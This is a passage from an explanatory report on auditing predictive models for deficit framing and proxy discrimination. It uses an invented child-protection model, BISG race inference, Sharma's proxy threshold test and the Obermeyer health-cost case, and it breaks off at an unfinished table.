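4. Record who judged the feature, how they are connected to the affected group, and their reasons. Quiroz de la Sierra has researchers describe their own position at the start of a project. Repeating this for individual features is an inference.

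5. Have members of the affected group make or check the judgements. Both frameworks require Indigenous participation, and it is common advice elsewhere. Khan, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations*, found it in 15 of the 18 publications they reviewed. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of the videos YouTube recommends to Kyrgyz children, adds that researchers should consult communities or draw on qualitative research before they decide what to measure.

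6. Read the list as a whole and note what is missing. The Californian study did this, and it is the step closest to Walter's own argument.

The record should also state how much power the community reviewers had. West and colleagues describe a 2013 ethical review of a proposed New Zealand model for predicting harm to children. The reviewers used a Māori research-ethics framework with three levels of relationship: consultation, engagement and guardianship. They applied only the first two because they considered Māori control unobtainable in a model run by a government department. "Māori reviewers checked this feature" could therefore mean that the reviewers could veto it or only that they were asked for their opinion.

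### An invented child-protection model

This example uses an invented model that estimates the chance that a child will enter state care within two years of a notification, which is a report of concern to the child-protection agency. Staff who answer the agency's phone line see the score and the main features behind it when they decide whether to investigate.

| Feature | D it may express | What a defender would say | Rewording or replacement |
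|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier notifications** | Dysfunction, if every report counts as evidence against the family | Several reports over time may be the only sign of abuse | Separate counts of reports that investigators confirmed, rejected or never examined |
| **Benefit receipt** | Deprivation | Lack of money strains families, and the agency can help | Unmet needs for food, housing or childcare, used to offer help |
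| **Number of addresses** | Dysfunction, or difference if the norm is one settled household | Frequent moves disrupt school and make a child harder to find | Moves that interrupted the child's schooling or care, with the reason |
| **Parent's own time in care** | Disadvantage | Parents who grew up in care may have less family help | Remove it, and ask what help the parent has and wants now |
| **Caseworker's rating of cooperation** | Dysfunction | Nobody can confirm that a child is safe without seeing the child | Whether the caseworker saw the child, and why any visit did not take place |
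| **Support from relatives** | None if the question is broad; deprivation or difference if it counts only some relatives | It records a strength and may prevent an unnecessary removal | Everyone who regularly helps to care for the child, as named by the family |

The case for counting earlier notifications is strong, because a single notification may reveal little. But a notification records someone else's decision to report the family, and one hostile neighbour can file several. Counting confirmed notifications separately keeps most of the useful information, although confirmation still depends on whom the agency chose to investigate.

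A parent's own time in care is harder to defend as a feature. The parent was a child then, the state made the decision, and the parent cannot change the record now. Gordon and Webb examine how officials can come to see people they once considered vulnerable as a future risk to others. This feature makes that change explicit, since the agency uses its own earlier intervention as evidence against the person it was meant to protect. If staff see only "care history: yes" and treat the parent as a risk because of it, a reviewer could reasonably add dehumanisation.

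Even support from relatives, which looks like the most positive feature, can mislead, depending on whom the form counts. The Australian Centre for Child Protection's *Child protection risk assessment and Australian First Nations families* criticises existing assessments as deficit-oriented and calls for them to take account of Aboriginal child-rearing norms. If several households share a child's care but the form counts only adults living at the child's address, the record will show a lack of support even though the child has plenty.

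A completed record for one feature might look like this, again with invented details.

| Item | Entry for "number of addresses" |
|---|---|
| **Wording on the screen** | "Residential instability" |
| **Source** | Housing and benefit files, matched by name and date of birth |
| **Values** | Different addresses in three years; families in neither file count as having one |
| **Implication** | The parents cannot provide a settled home |
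| **Other explanations** | A lease ended; a parent left a violent partner; a clerk wrote one address in two ways |
| **Analyst's judgement** | Dysfunction |
| **Community reviewers' judgement** | Two of three chose difference, because children in their community often stay with relatives; one agreed with the analyst |
| **Decision** | Count only moves that interrupted schooling or care, then retest the model |

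A feature's implications also depend on how an agency uses it. The New Zealand benefit model that Brown and colleagues examined has inputs similar to some of these. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *How our Youth Service for NEET works*, the model uses school leavers' past contact with the child-protection agency and their parents' benefit records. The service is for young people not in education, employment or training. In the same document, the ministry defends the inputs as signs that someone may need extra support, and adds that participants can ask for more or less help at any time. That defence is stronger for a voluntary service than it would be for an investigation, even if both used the same data.

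Even when an agency offers help, the type of help can imply that the parents are at fault. The 2013 New Zealand review warned against recording structural problems as "parental deficits". Commenting on the review, the Canadian First Nations child-welfare advocate Cindy Blackstock argued that developers should design the model and the services together, because existing services often make the same mistake. For example, a model might correctly identify families who need better housing, but the agency might then send them to parenting classes.

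Some communities also have a practical reason to keep deficit features. *The case for decolonizing data sources in indigenous evaluation and research* points out that Indigenous communities in the United States must demonstrate problems to receive support, and that greater deficits sometimes bring more funding. An agency can often keep a poverty measure for planning services but leave it out of individual scores.

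### Would two reviewers agree?

Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers agree when they apply the five D's. The terms overlap, so some disagreement is likely. One reviewer might classify benefit receipt as deprivation and another as disadvantage, which matters little if both would change the feature in the same way. Disagreement matters more if one reviewer sees a harmful framing and the other sees a neutral fact.

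Reviewers may also be using different definitions of deficit framing. The health-register team defined it as locating the cause of disparities in Indigenous people or their culture. Under that definition, a column headed "months on benefit" might pass because it does not blame anyone. A reviewer who asks whether the model describes people mainly by their problems might reject the same column. Reviewers should agree on a definition before they start.

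Two reviewers can then judge the features separately and compare their answers. The percentage of matching answers can be misleading when they object to nearly everything. Suppose each flags 36 of 40 features and they agree on 34, or 85%. Two people who each flagged 90% of the features at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

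(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these reviewers dislike the list in general but agree very little on which features are the problem. With only six features, as in the invented model, kappa would be too unstable to be very useful, and the written reasons would be more informative.

Two reviewers from similar backgrounds could agree on every feature and miss the same problems, like the statisticians Walter criticised, so high agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Members of the affected group can also disagree, and Indigenous peoples have many different cultures, so one person should not have to speak for all of them. The record should keep minority opinions rather than average them away.

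### Can a strength be a proxy?

A favourable description can reveal group membership as easily as an unfavourable one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 families in a district are Indigenous, and the agency asks whether a child regularly stays with relatives. If 60% of Indigenous families and 20% of others say yes, 60 of the 240 families who say yes will be Indigenous. That is 25%, compared with 10% across the district. The answer alone isn't enough to identify a family as Indigenous, but other features can add to the evidence. Features about language or ceremonies would reveal far more.

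A feature with a positive name can still raise a family's risk score. If the agency often places children with relatives and records those placements as entry into state care, families with willing relatives may have more recorded entries, and "support from relatives" could then raise their scores. Reviewers should check whether each feature raises or lowers the score before they call it a strength.

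Deficit features can also be proxies. Jenkins and Tilbury found in *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment* (2024) that most items on a Queensland child-protection form predicted race better than they predicted a family's return to the system. A review of the items' wording would not have revealed this, so every feature needs a proxy test, including any replacement.

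### Does better wording change any decision?

Changing only the name of a feature does not change any score, because the calculation uses values rather than names. Reversing the feature usually makes no difference either. Many models add up their features on a scale called log-odds and convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the total starts at −3, and the model adds 1.2 if a caseworker has marked a parent "uncooperative". If the developers rename the feature "cooperative", swap its ones and zeros, and retrain the model, the total starts at −1.8 and the model subtracts 1.2 for a cooperative parent. In both versions, the uncooperative parent scores 0.14 and the cooperative one 0.05.

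Removing an offensive feature may change little. New Zealand's Department of Corrections developed a score called RoC*RoI to predict reconviction, and the original version gave weight to Māori ethnicity. Tom Hemopo challenged it before the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the government. In 2004 the department reduced the weight to zero and adjusted other variables to maintain accuracy. The Tribunal understood that officials had re-examined the variable because of its "negative connotations" and would have kept it if accuracy had depended on it.

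West and colleagues argue that the other variables then acted as proxies for ethnicity, and that the change made the problem harder to audit. Individual scores may have changed even though overall accuracy did not, but large changes are unlikely because ethnicity is strongly correlated with the other variables.

Hemopo also reported that Māori still received higher scores when he entered identical details apart from ethnicity. Proxies cannot explain this, though West and colleagues consider it unsurprising. If ethnicity has no weight, two entries that differ only in ethnicity must produce the same score. Either the version he tested still used ethnicity or some other detail differed.

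A feature's wording can affect decisions because staff may react differently to "uncooperative parent" than to "caseworker has not yet seen the child", even when the score is the same. An agency could test this by randomly assigning staff to see one label or the other on the same practice cases. Changing a question on a form can also change what caseworkers record. Rating a parent's cooperation encourages caseworkers to judge character, whereas explaining why a visit failed might lead them to record that the parent was at work or that the caseworker cancelled.

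When a feature's recorded values change, developers should train the old and new versions of the model on the same cases and compare which families each one flags. Suppose both flag 500 families out of 10,000, and 460 families appear on both lists. The new feature has changed the result for 80 families, adding 40 and removing 40. Reviewers should find out which groups those families belong to and read their files. If the two lists are identical, the new wording may still be more respectful, but the agency can't claim the change made the model's decisions fairer.

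## How to measure whether a feature stands in for group membership

To test whether a feature is a proxy, a reviewer needs to know its value for each person in the data and whether that person belongs to a particular group. The agency already has the feature values, but group membership takes more work to establish because the reviewer has to decide which groups matter and then find out who belongs to them.

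### Which groups to test

Discrimination law supplies a starting list of groups to compare, and many researchers don't look beyond it. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 90% compared demographic groups, most often by sex (67%) or by race and ethnicity (64%). Only 19% used socioeconomic groups, such as those based on income or insurance type, and 14% used clinical ones. No study looked at disability, which the law protects in many countries, or at patients with limited English. The review covered one database and only papers that used the phrase "bias mitigation", so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

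The same team asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers whom three predictive tools at Stanford Health Care might harm, and they named 11 groups. For a tool that discourages unnecessary blood tests, one clinician mentioned dialysis patients, whose results fluctuate. For a tool that predicts which patients will return to hospital, people worried about those who speak little English or have no stable housing. Most of these were concerns rather than measured failures. But Mahamadou and colleagues cite an evaluation of a breast-cancer screening system that performed equally well across race, ethnicity and age but worse for some groups defined by their scans or type of disease, a difference that a review limited to demographic groups would have missed.

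Reviewers of a welfare or child-protection model could ask the same question of claimants, parents and frontline staff, who might name lone parents, recent migrants or people who grew up in care.

Broad categories can hide a proxy. A district might identify Samoan families almost perfectly and still be a weak sign of the combined category "Asian American and Pacific Islander". The result also depends on the population tested, so a reviewer should run the test on the people the model will score. Weerts and colleagues point out that an insurer's customers differ from the general public because marketing and prices attract certain people, so a feature may reveal a group among the customers but not in the country as a whole, or the reverse.

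### Where group labels come from

An organisation can ask people which groups they belong to, have someone else assign them to groups from a photograph or file, or infer membership statistically. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) compares these three methods.

| Method | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Asking people** | Usually the most accurate, and people know about it | Many decline to answer |
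| **Assigning labels by observation** | Fewer gaps | Less accurate, and useless for characteristics that nobody can see |
| **Inferring labels** | Cheap, and covers almost everyone | The errors can bias the analysis, and people may never learn of it |

All three create a record that someone could misuse. A file on migration status could help a government find people to deport, and removing names does not always keep people anonymous. Organisations also find new uses for data. The US government built a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, it told the Bureau of Prisons to use the tool when choosing whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic.

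An accurate label can also be the wrong one for an audit's purpose. A landlord who discriminates reacts to how an applicant looks or sounds, so an audit based on how people describe themselves could miss some of the discrimination. An audit of eligibility for an Indigenous health programme would instead need labels based on self-identification or community recognition.

For these reasons, Andrus and Villeneuve want the affected groups to have a say in whether and how anyone collects such data, which is also what Indigenous data sovereignty requires. They add that interviews and small studies can sometimes reveal unequal treatment without a large database. Alternatively, a trusted third party can hold the labels and run the test, so that the organisation making the decisions never sees them.

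### How US lenders infer race

US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but generally bars them from asking applicants for their race, except for mortgages, where it requires them to ask. Lenders and regulators therefore estimate it, usually by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two sets of census figures:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

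The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the race. The second is the share of the race's population that lives in the area. Suppose there are only two groups, and that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. An applicant with this surname lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black people in the country and 1 in every 10,000 White people. The products are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. A later version, BIFSG, also uses the first name.

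The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to address. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other. The method also cannot distinguish groups that the census tables combine.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders check their models. Staff usually begin by reading the list of features to look for protected characteristics and to judge whether each feature has an intuitive connection with repaying a loan. They then search for features that correlate strongly with a protected characteristic. Many lenders keep a red list of forbidden features, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list of those with a clear connection to credit. But practices vary widely, and there is no agreed numerical threshold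 for moving a feature from green to yellow or from yellow to red.

The interviews took place before federal regulators pulled back on disparate impact, the rule against neutral practices that burden one group without justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed the rule from its main regulation on credit discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Two organisations sued over the bureau's changes in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Reviews of individual features mainly guard against disparate treatment, meaning decisions based on race or a stand-in for it, which the law still forbids.

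### How inferred race distorts an audit

North Carolina's public voter file includes voters' self-reported race, so researchers can check inferred labels against it. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) applied BIFSG to 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes and gave each person the most probable label.

| Self-reported race | Voters | Labelled Black | Labelled White |
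|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 433,825 | 280,480 (65%) | 140,072 (32%) |
| **White** | 1,238,168 | 82,036 (7%) | 1,126,267 (91%) |

The paper gives an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, which is the share of people labelled Black who are Black. It does not measure how many Black voters the method misses. The first row of the table shows that the method correctly labels 65% of Black voters and misses the other 35%.

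The researchers then matched each voter to the average monthly car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code, and compared each group's premiums with those of White voters.

| Group | Gap using self-reported race | Gap if only mixing mattered | Gap using inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| **Hispanic** | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
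| **Asian** | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Inferred race overstated the gap for Black voters and understated it for Hispanic and Asian voters. Two effects work in opposite directions. The first is that wrong labels mix the groups, and the middle column shows this effect alone. More than a fifth of the people labelled Black are White, which lowers that group's average to $2.08 above the true White average. The people labelled White include 140,072 Black voters, who raise that group's average by $0.37. The gap between the two labelled groups is therefore $1.71.

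The other effect arises because the errors follow a geographical pattern. BIFSG relies partly on address, so it tends to label people in mostly Black areas as Black and to miss Black people elsewhere. Premiums were higher in areas with more Black residents, so the people labelled Black came disproportionately from areas with high premiums, and for them this effect outweighed the mixing. Even after Xin and colleagues allowed for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was $2.27 with inferred race and $1.74 with self-reported race.

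The premiums in this dataset depend directly on ZIP code, so address influences both the label and the price. The overstatement may be smaller for outcomes that depend less on where people live. An auditor who has only inferred labels usually can't tell which effect is stronger. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* also warns that poor substitutes for group labels can make bias look larger or smaller than it is.

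Inferred labels also weaken proxy tests. In an example from Sharma, an estimator gives every member of a group a probability of 0.9 and every non-member 0.1. If 95% of the people with a certain feature value are members, their average probability will be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the feature looks less revealing than it is. A reviewer who has true labels for a sample of people can measure the average probabilities for members and non-members and correct for this, but only if the estimator's errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. The correction fails for ZIP codes, the best-known proxy for race, because BISG, the estimate of race lenders usually use, is itself based partly on location.

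### Correlation, mutual information and AUC

With usable labels, a reviewer can calculate how closely a feature and a group are connected. Three measures are common.

| Measure | What it captures | No connection | Perfect connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation** | How closely the two follow a straight line | 0 | 1 or −1 |
| **Mutual information** | How much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the group | 0 | Depends on the size of the group |
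| **AUC** | The chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member | 0.5 | 1 |

Correlation is the simplest measure, but it misses patterns that rise and then fall. If a group consists mostly of people in their forties, its members may have the same average age as everyone else, in which case the correlation between age and group membership will be close to zero.

Mutual information detects patterns of any shape, but its scores are hard to interpret. Weerts and colleagues calculated it for the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The best candidate proxy for sex was "relationship", a person's position in the household, with a score of 0.271. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but the version they calculated cannot exceed about 0.64 for sex in these data. Knowing "relationship" therefore removes roughly 43% of the uncertainty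 about a person's sex.

A cross-table is more informative than the overall score. Of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, 19,715 are male, and of the 2,331 listed as wives, 2,328 are female. Other categories, such as "own child", contain both sexes in similar numbers and lower the overall score. The feature almost perfectly predicts sex for nearly half the people in the data and gives little information about most of the others.

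AUC requires a score that ranks people. A single numeric feature can serve as the score. For several features, the reviewer trains a second model to predict the group and uses its output as the score, which makes AUC the most useful of the three measures for finding combinations of features that stand in for the group. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one under review, since a simpler model could miss connections that the deployed model can use. The reviewer should also calculate the AUC on people left out of the training data, because a flexible model can memorise who belongs to the group.

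All three measures average over the whole population. If a feature predicts group membership with near certainty for a few people but gives no information about the rest, the average will be low.

### Sharma's test

In November 2026 Sharma proposed a test based on the most revealing part of a feature instead of an average. Sharma works for Upstart, a US company that runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research, has a commercial interest in the method and has patent applications pending. Sharma acknowledges that the paper reflects a lender's point of view and does not directly represent loan applicants.

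The test has three steps:

1. Divide the feature into regions. For a feature with separate categories, such as country of birth, each category is a region. For a number, such as income, each region can be a range that contains the same number of people.
2. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region, and find the highest share.
3. Flag the feature if that share is at least T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

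Here π is the base rate, the group's share of everyone in the data, and B is the strength of evidence the reviewer requires, measured as how many times more common the region is among members than among non-members. If 10% of members live in a postcode and 1% of non-members do, the postcode provides evidence of strength 10.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Before anyone looks at the feature, the odds that a person belongs to the group are π / (1 − π). Evidence of strength B multiplies those odds by B. Converting the new odds back to a share gives T.

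The threshold depends on the size of the group because equally strong evidence leads to different shares. A fixed threshold, such as 95%, would require far stronger evidence to flag a feature for small groups than for large ones.

| Group's base rate | Threshold T when B = 19 | B needed to reach a fixed 95% |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0.16 | 1,881 |
| **3%** | 0.37 | 614 |
| **20%** | 0.83 | 76 |
| **50%** | 0.95 | 19 |
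| **80%** | 0.99 | 4.75 |

This matters most for Indigenous peoples and other small minorities. A reviewer who used a fixed 95% threshold would almost never find a proxy for them and might conclude that the model has none.

No law or statistical principle determines B. Sharma mostly uses 19 as an illustration and suggests that lenders find reference points by calculating B for features they already accept, such as credit scores. They could also set two levels of B to sort features into low, medium and high risk. This approach would make decisions more consistent than informal lists do, but it takes current practice as the standard. If lenders have accepted a revealing feature for years because nobody challenged it, using that feature as a reference point will raise the level of B at which they worry about other features.

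A value of 19 is also lenient towards the model. In the earlier example of two districts, group A made up half the population and 80% of district 1, so the strength of evidence is only 4. At B = 19 the threshold is 0.95, so the test would not flag district as a proxy, even though the model's false positive rate was four times as high for group A as for group B. At B = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and the test would flag it. Reviewers should report the strength of evidence for each feature as well as whether it passed.

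Some definitions of a proxy also depend on the target. Under one that Sharma attributes to the US Federal Reserve, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the target entirely through its connection with the group. Sharma objects that the same feature could then be a proxy in one model and not in another. The definition can also miss a proxy when the records are biased, as in the example of the two districts. Because inspection was uneven, residents of district 1 had more recorded fraud whichever group they belonged to. District therefore predicts the target even among people of the same group, so it is not a proxy by this definition.

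### Results on artificial and public data

Sharma first tried the test on artificial data, where the true connection is known. Each dataset had 10,000 records and a group with a base rate of 20%, so the threshold at B = 19 was 0.826. One feature rose steadily with the probability of membership. Another had a pocket, a narrow range in the middle where most people were members. The third was a yes-or-no feature that applied to 1% of people, most of them members. The table gives average results when all three were strong proxies.

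| Artificial feature | Highest group share | Correlation | Mutual information | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady rise** | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.263 | 0.94 |
| **Pocket in the middle** | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.126 | 0.52 |
| **Rare value** | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.012 | 0.51 |

The highest group share exceeded the threshold for all three features. The other measures were high for the steady rise, but correlation and AUC barely detected the pocket, and mutual information and AUC barely detected the rare value.

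The comparison somewhat understates what AUC can detect, because Sharma ranked people by the raw value of each numeric feature, which cannot pick out a range in the middle. A model that learned where the pocket was would have an AUC of about 0.72. That is still modest for a feature that identifies some people's group with 90% certainty, but it would be hard to overlook. The new test is also unreliable near the threshold. When Sharma built features whose most revealing region was exactly at 0.826, the average estimates were between 0.74 and 0.81, so the test would often have failed to flag them.

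On the Adult dataset, again with B = 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female. It also flagged work in private households as a proxy for female, since women held 94% of those jobs. Several countries of birth were proxies for race, including Jamaica and Haiti for Black people and the Philippines, China, India and Vietnam for Asian and Pacific Islander people.

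Mutual information ranked the countries in a less useful order. For the Asian and Pacific Islander group, birth in the United States had the highest score, though only 1% of people born there belonged to the group. Birth in the United States is informative in that it makes membership less likely for a very large number of people, but it does not identify any members. Birth in China had a much lower score, even though 98% of the 122 people born there were members.

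A flag means that group membership is far more common among people with the value than in the rest of the data, but it does not always mean that most of them are members. For example, the test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for "other" race, which made up 0.8% of the data, although only 20% of the 103 people born there belonged to that group.

The test flagged no proxy features for American Indians, who were 1% of the Adult dataset. This is weak evidence about real systems, because the dataset has no addresses, surnames or records of contact with agencies, the features most likely to reveal Indigenous status.

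The choice of B also affected a result from California. In 2018 census data, 29% of people without a high-school diploma were in the category "some other race", compared with about 12% of the whole dataset. Sharma set B at 3 for this test, which gave a threshold of 0.28, and education failed. If B had been 19, the threshold would have been about 0.72 and education would have passed easily.

### One postcode

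In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 people, a group has 300 members, or 3%. One postcode contains 100 people, and 45 of them belong to the group.

| | Members | Non-members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Live in the postcode** | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| **Live elsewhere** | 255 | 9,645 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The reviewer turns the postcode into a yes-or-no feature and calculates the usual measures. The correlation with membership is about 0.25. The AUC is about 0.57, slightly better than guessing, because 255 of the 300 members live outside the postcode and the feature cannot distinguish them from anyone else there. Mutual information is about 0.009 out of a possible 0.135. A reviewer who looked only at these numbers would probably put the postcode on the green list.

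Sharma's test gives a different answer. With B = 19, the threshold is

T = (19 × 0.03) / (0.97 + 19 × 0.03) = 0.57 / 1.54 ≈ 0.37

The group's share of the postcode is 0.45, so the test flags it. Membership is 15 times as common there as in the whole dataset. The strength of evidence is about 26, because 15% of members live in the postcode and only 0.57% of non-members do.

With a fixed threshold of 0.95, the postcode would be flagged only if at least 95 of its 100 residents were members. But a model that gave everyone in this postcode a high score would affect 15% of the group and less than 1% of everyone else.

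The flag shows that the postcode can reveal group membership, but not that using it is wrong or unlawful, or whether the agency should remove or alter it, as Sharma also proposes.

### Small cells and many tests

The share in a small region can be high by chance. Suppose the same 10,000 people lived in 2,000 postcodes of five people each, and the group's members were scattered at random. Two members among five residents make a share of 0.40, which exceeds the threshold of 0.37. About 17 postcodes would exceed the threshold by chance, and the test would flag postcode as a proxy even though postcode is unrelated to group membership.

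To prevent this, Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with a cautious estimate of the share, a lower bound that the true share has about a 95% chance of exceeding, given the number of people in the region. For two members out of five, the bound is far below 0.37, so the false alarms disappear. For the postcode with 45 members out of 100, the bound is about 0.3700 and the unrounded threshold is 0.3701, so the postcode narrowly passes this version of the test after failing on its observed share. One more member would have reversed the result. A reviewer should treat such a case as uncertain and look for more data rather than record a pass.

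Another safeguard is to ignore regions with few people, but this can hide the smallest communities. Sharma left out values with fewer than 30 records, which excluded birth in Laos. Weerts and colleagues had noticed this value in the same data because all 23 people born there were Asian or Pacific Islander, though they too were cautious about such a small number. An agency with several years of records could combine them before deciding that a community is too small to test.

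Regions can also be too large. If a reviewer divides income into ten ranges of 1,000 people, a range that contained all 300 members of the group would have a share of only 0.30. The test could therefore never flag income for this group at B = 19, however revealing income was. A flag would require at least 13 ranges, and many more for a realistic pattern. A boundary between two ranges can also split a pocket of members, which lowers the share in each. Overlapping ranges solve this problem but add comparisons.

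Testing a model with 40 features, averaging 25 values each, for six groups requires 6,000 comparisons, even without combinations. As a reviewer examines more regions, the highest share they find is likely to rise by chance. Sharma warns about this, but the published lower bounds use the same 5% error level for each value, with no correction for the number of values. A simple precaution is to split the records randomly in half, search for proxies in one half, and confirm them in the other. This halves the number of people in each region, so for very small groups the reviewer may have to choose between false alarms and missed proxies.

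### Features that reveal the group only together

Sharma's test examines one feature at a time, so it can miss proxies that work only in combination. For example, suppose the data contain equal numbers of men and women, which makes the threshold at B = 19 equal to 0.95. Suppose also that the data include 1,000 graduates of the former boys' school. The 500 oldest are all men, and the 500 youngest are half men and half women.

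| People | Share who are men | Flagged at 0.95? |
|---|---|---|
| **All graduates of the school** | 75% | No |
| **All older people in the data** | About 50% | No |
| **Older graduates of the school** | 100% | Yes |

A reviewer who suspects this combination can create a new feature, "attended when the school admitted only boys", and test it. But nobody can anticipate every combination. With 40 features, there are 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, and many of the resulting regions would contain hardly anyone.

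The practical alternative is the second model, which predicts the group from all the features at once. Its AUC measures how well the full set ranks members above non-members. The reviewer can also treat the second model's output as a new feature and apply Sharma's test to it. If the people with the highest predicted probabilities belong to the group far more often than the base rate, the features together identify some members, even if each feature passed alone. This step extends the published test, and it too requires people whose records were not used in training.

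Finding out which features are responsible is harder, because several may carry the same information. If postcode and school both reveal the group, removing either one and retraining the second model may leave its AUC unchanged. The reviewer should remove related features together, such as everything that depends on where a person lives, then retrain the model and see whether its AUC falls.

A high AUC for the full set of features is common and not enough reason to reject a model. If the target is more common in one group, features that predict the target will usually carry some information about the group. Sharma accepts that such combinations may be necessary to predict whether people will repay a loan, and relies on tests of the model's results to check them.

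Proxy use, the feature's influence on the scores, needs a separate check. Weerts and colleagues suggest changing only that feature in a person's record and running the model again. If moving people from one postcode to another never changes their scores, the model makes no direct use of postcode. The check is much less reliable for combinations of features. To test whether a model uses skin colour in photographs, for example, a reviewer would need pairs of pictures that differ only in skin colour. With tabular data, changing one feature at a time can produce records of people who could not exist, and the model's scores for them mean very little.

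## How to find the source of a difference between groups

A proxy test shows whether a feature reveals group membership. A reviewer also needs to know whether the model treats the groups differently and, if so, why. Suppose a child-protection model gives one group of families higher scores on average. The gap could come from the target, the features or a real difference in need, and it often comes from more than one of these.

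| Source of the gap | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Investigators visit one group more often, so they confirm more harm there | Compare people with the same score on an independent measure of what the target stands for |
| **Features** | Neighbours report one group more readily, so its files show more earlier contacts | Divide the gap among the features, then find out how each one was recorded |
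| **Need** | More families in one group cannot afford food or heating | Compare families in similar circumstances |

It is best to start with the target, because the other two checks usually treat the recorded outcome as the truth.

### When spending stood in for illness

The best-known case of a faulty target comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offer extra appointments and attention from nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these algorithms, which did not use race, at a large academic hospital. They had scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked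 doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The problem was not visible in the average scores, which put Black patients at the 52nd percentile and White patients at the 50th. But Black patients were much sicker, averaging 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8.

The difference arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poor transport, competing demands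 from work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. The algorithm's accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

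They then trained three new models in the same way on the same features, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Target | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| **Avoidable cost** (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
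| **Active chronic conditions** | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Because nothing else changed, the differences between the rows must come from the target. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

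Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of illness too, since a patient needs to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but only people who receive care have these results, so the true gap may have been larger.

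Few reviewers have this much medical data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a measure called AEquity could identify the least biased of the same three targets using data from only 1,024 patients. AEquity still requires records of the alternative targets. A welfare agency that has only its own fraud findings could investigate a random sample of claimants, which would at least subject every group to the same scrutiny.

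### Why proxies make a biased target more harmful

In 2025, Ceccon and colleagues showed in experiments that proxies and label bias are worse in combination, and they also examined how much the strength of the proxies matters. Five of their datasets contained ordinary records and two contained medical images. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones in the training data, then measured the gap between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of people with a favourable outcome for whom the model correctly predicts it. They measured the strength of the proxies by the AUC of a second model that predicted the group.

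| Dataset and groups compared | AUC for predicting the group | Gap with no outcomes changed | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
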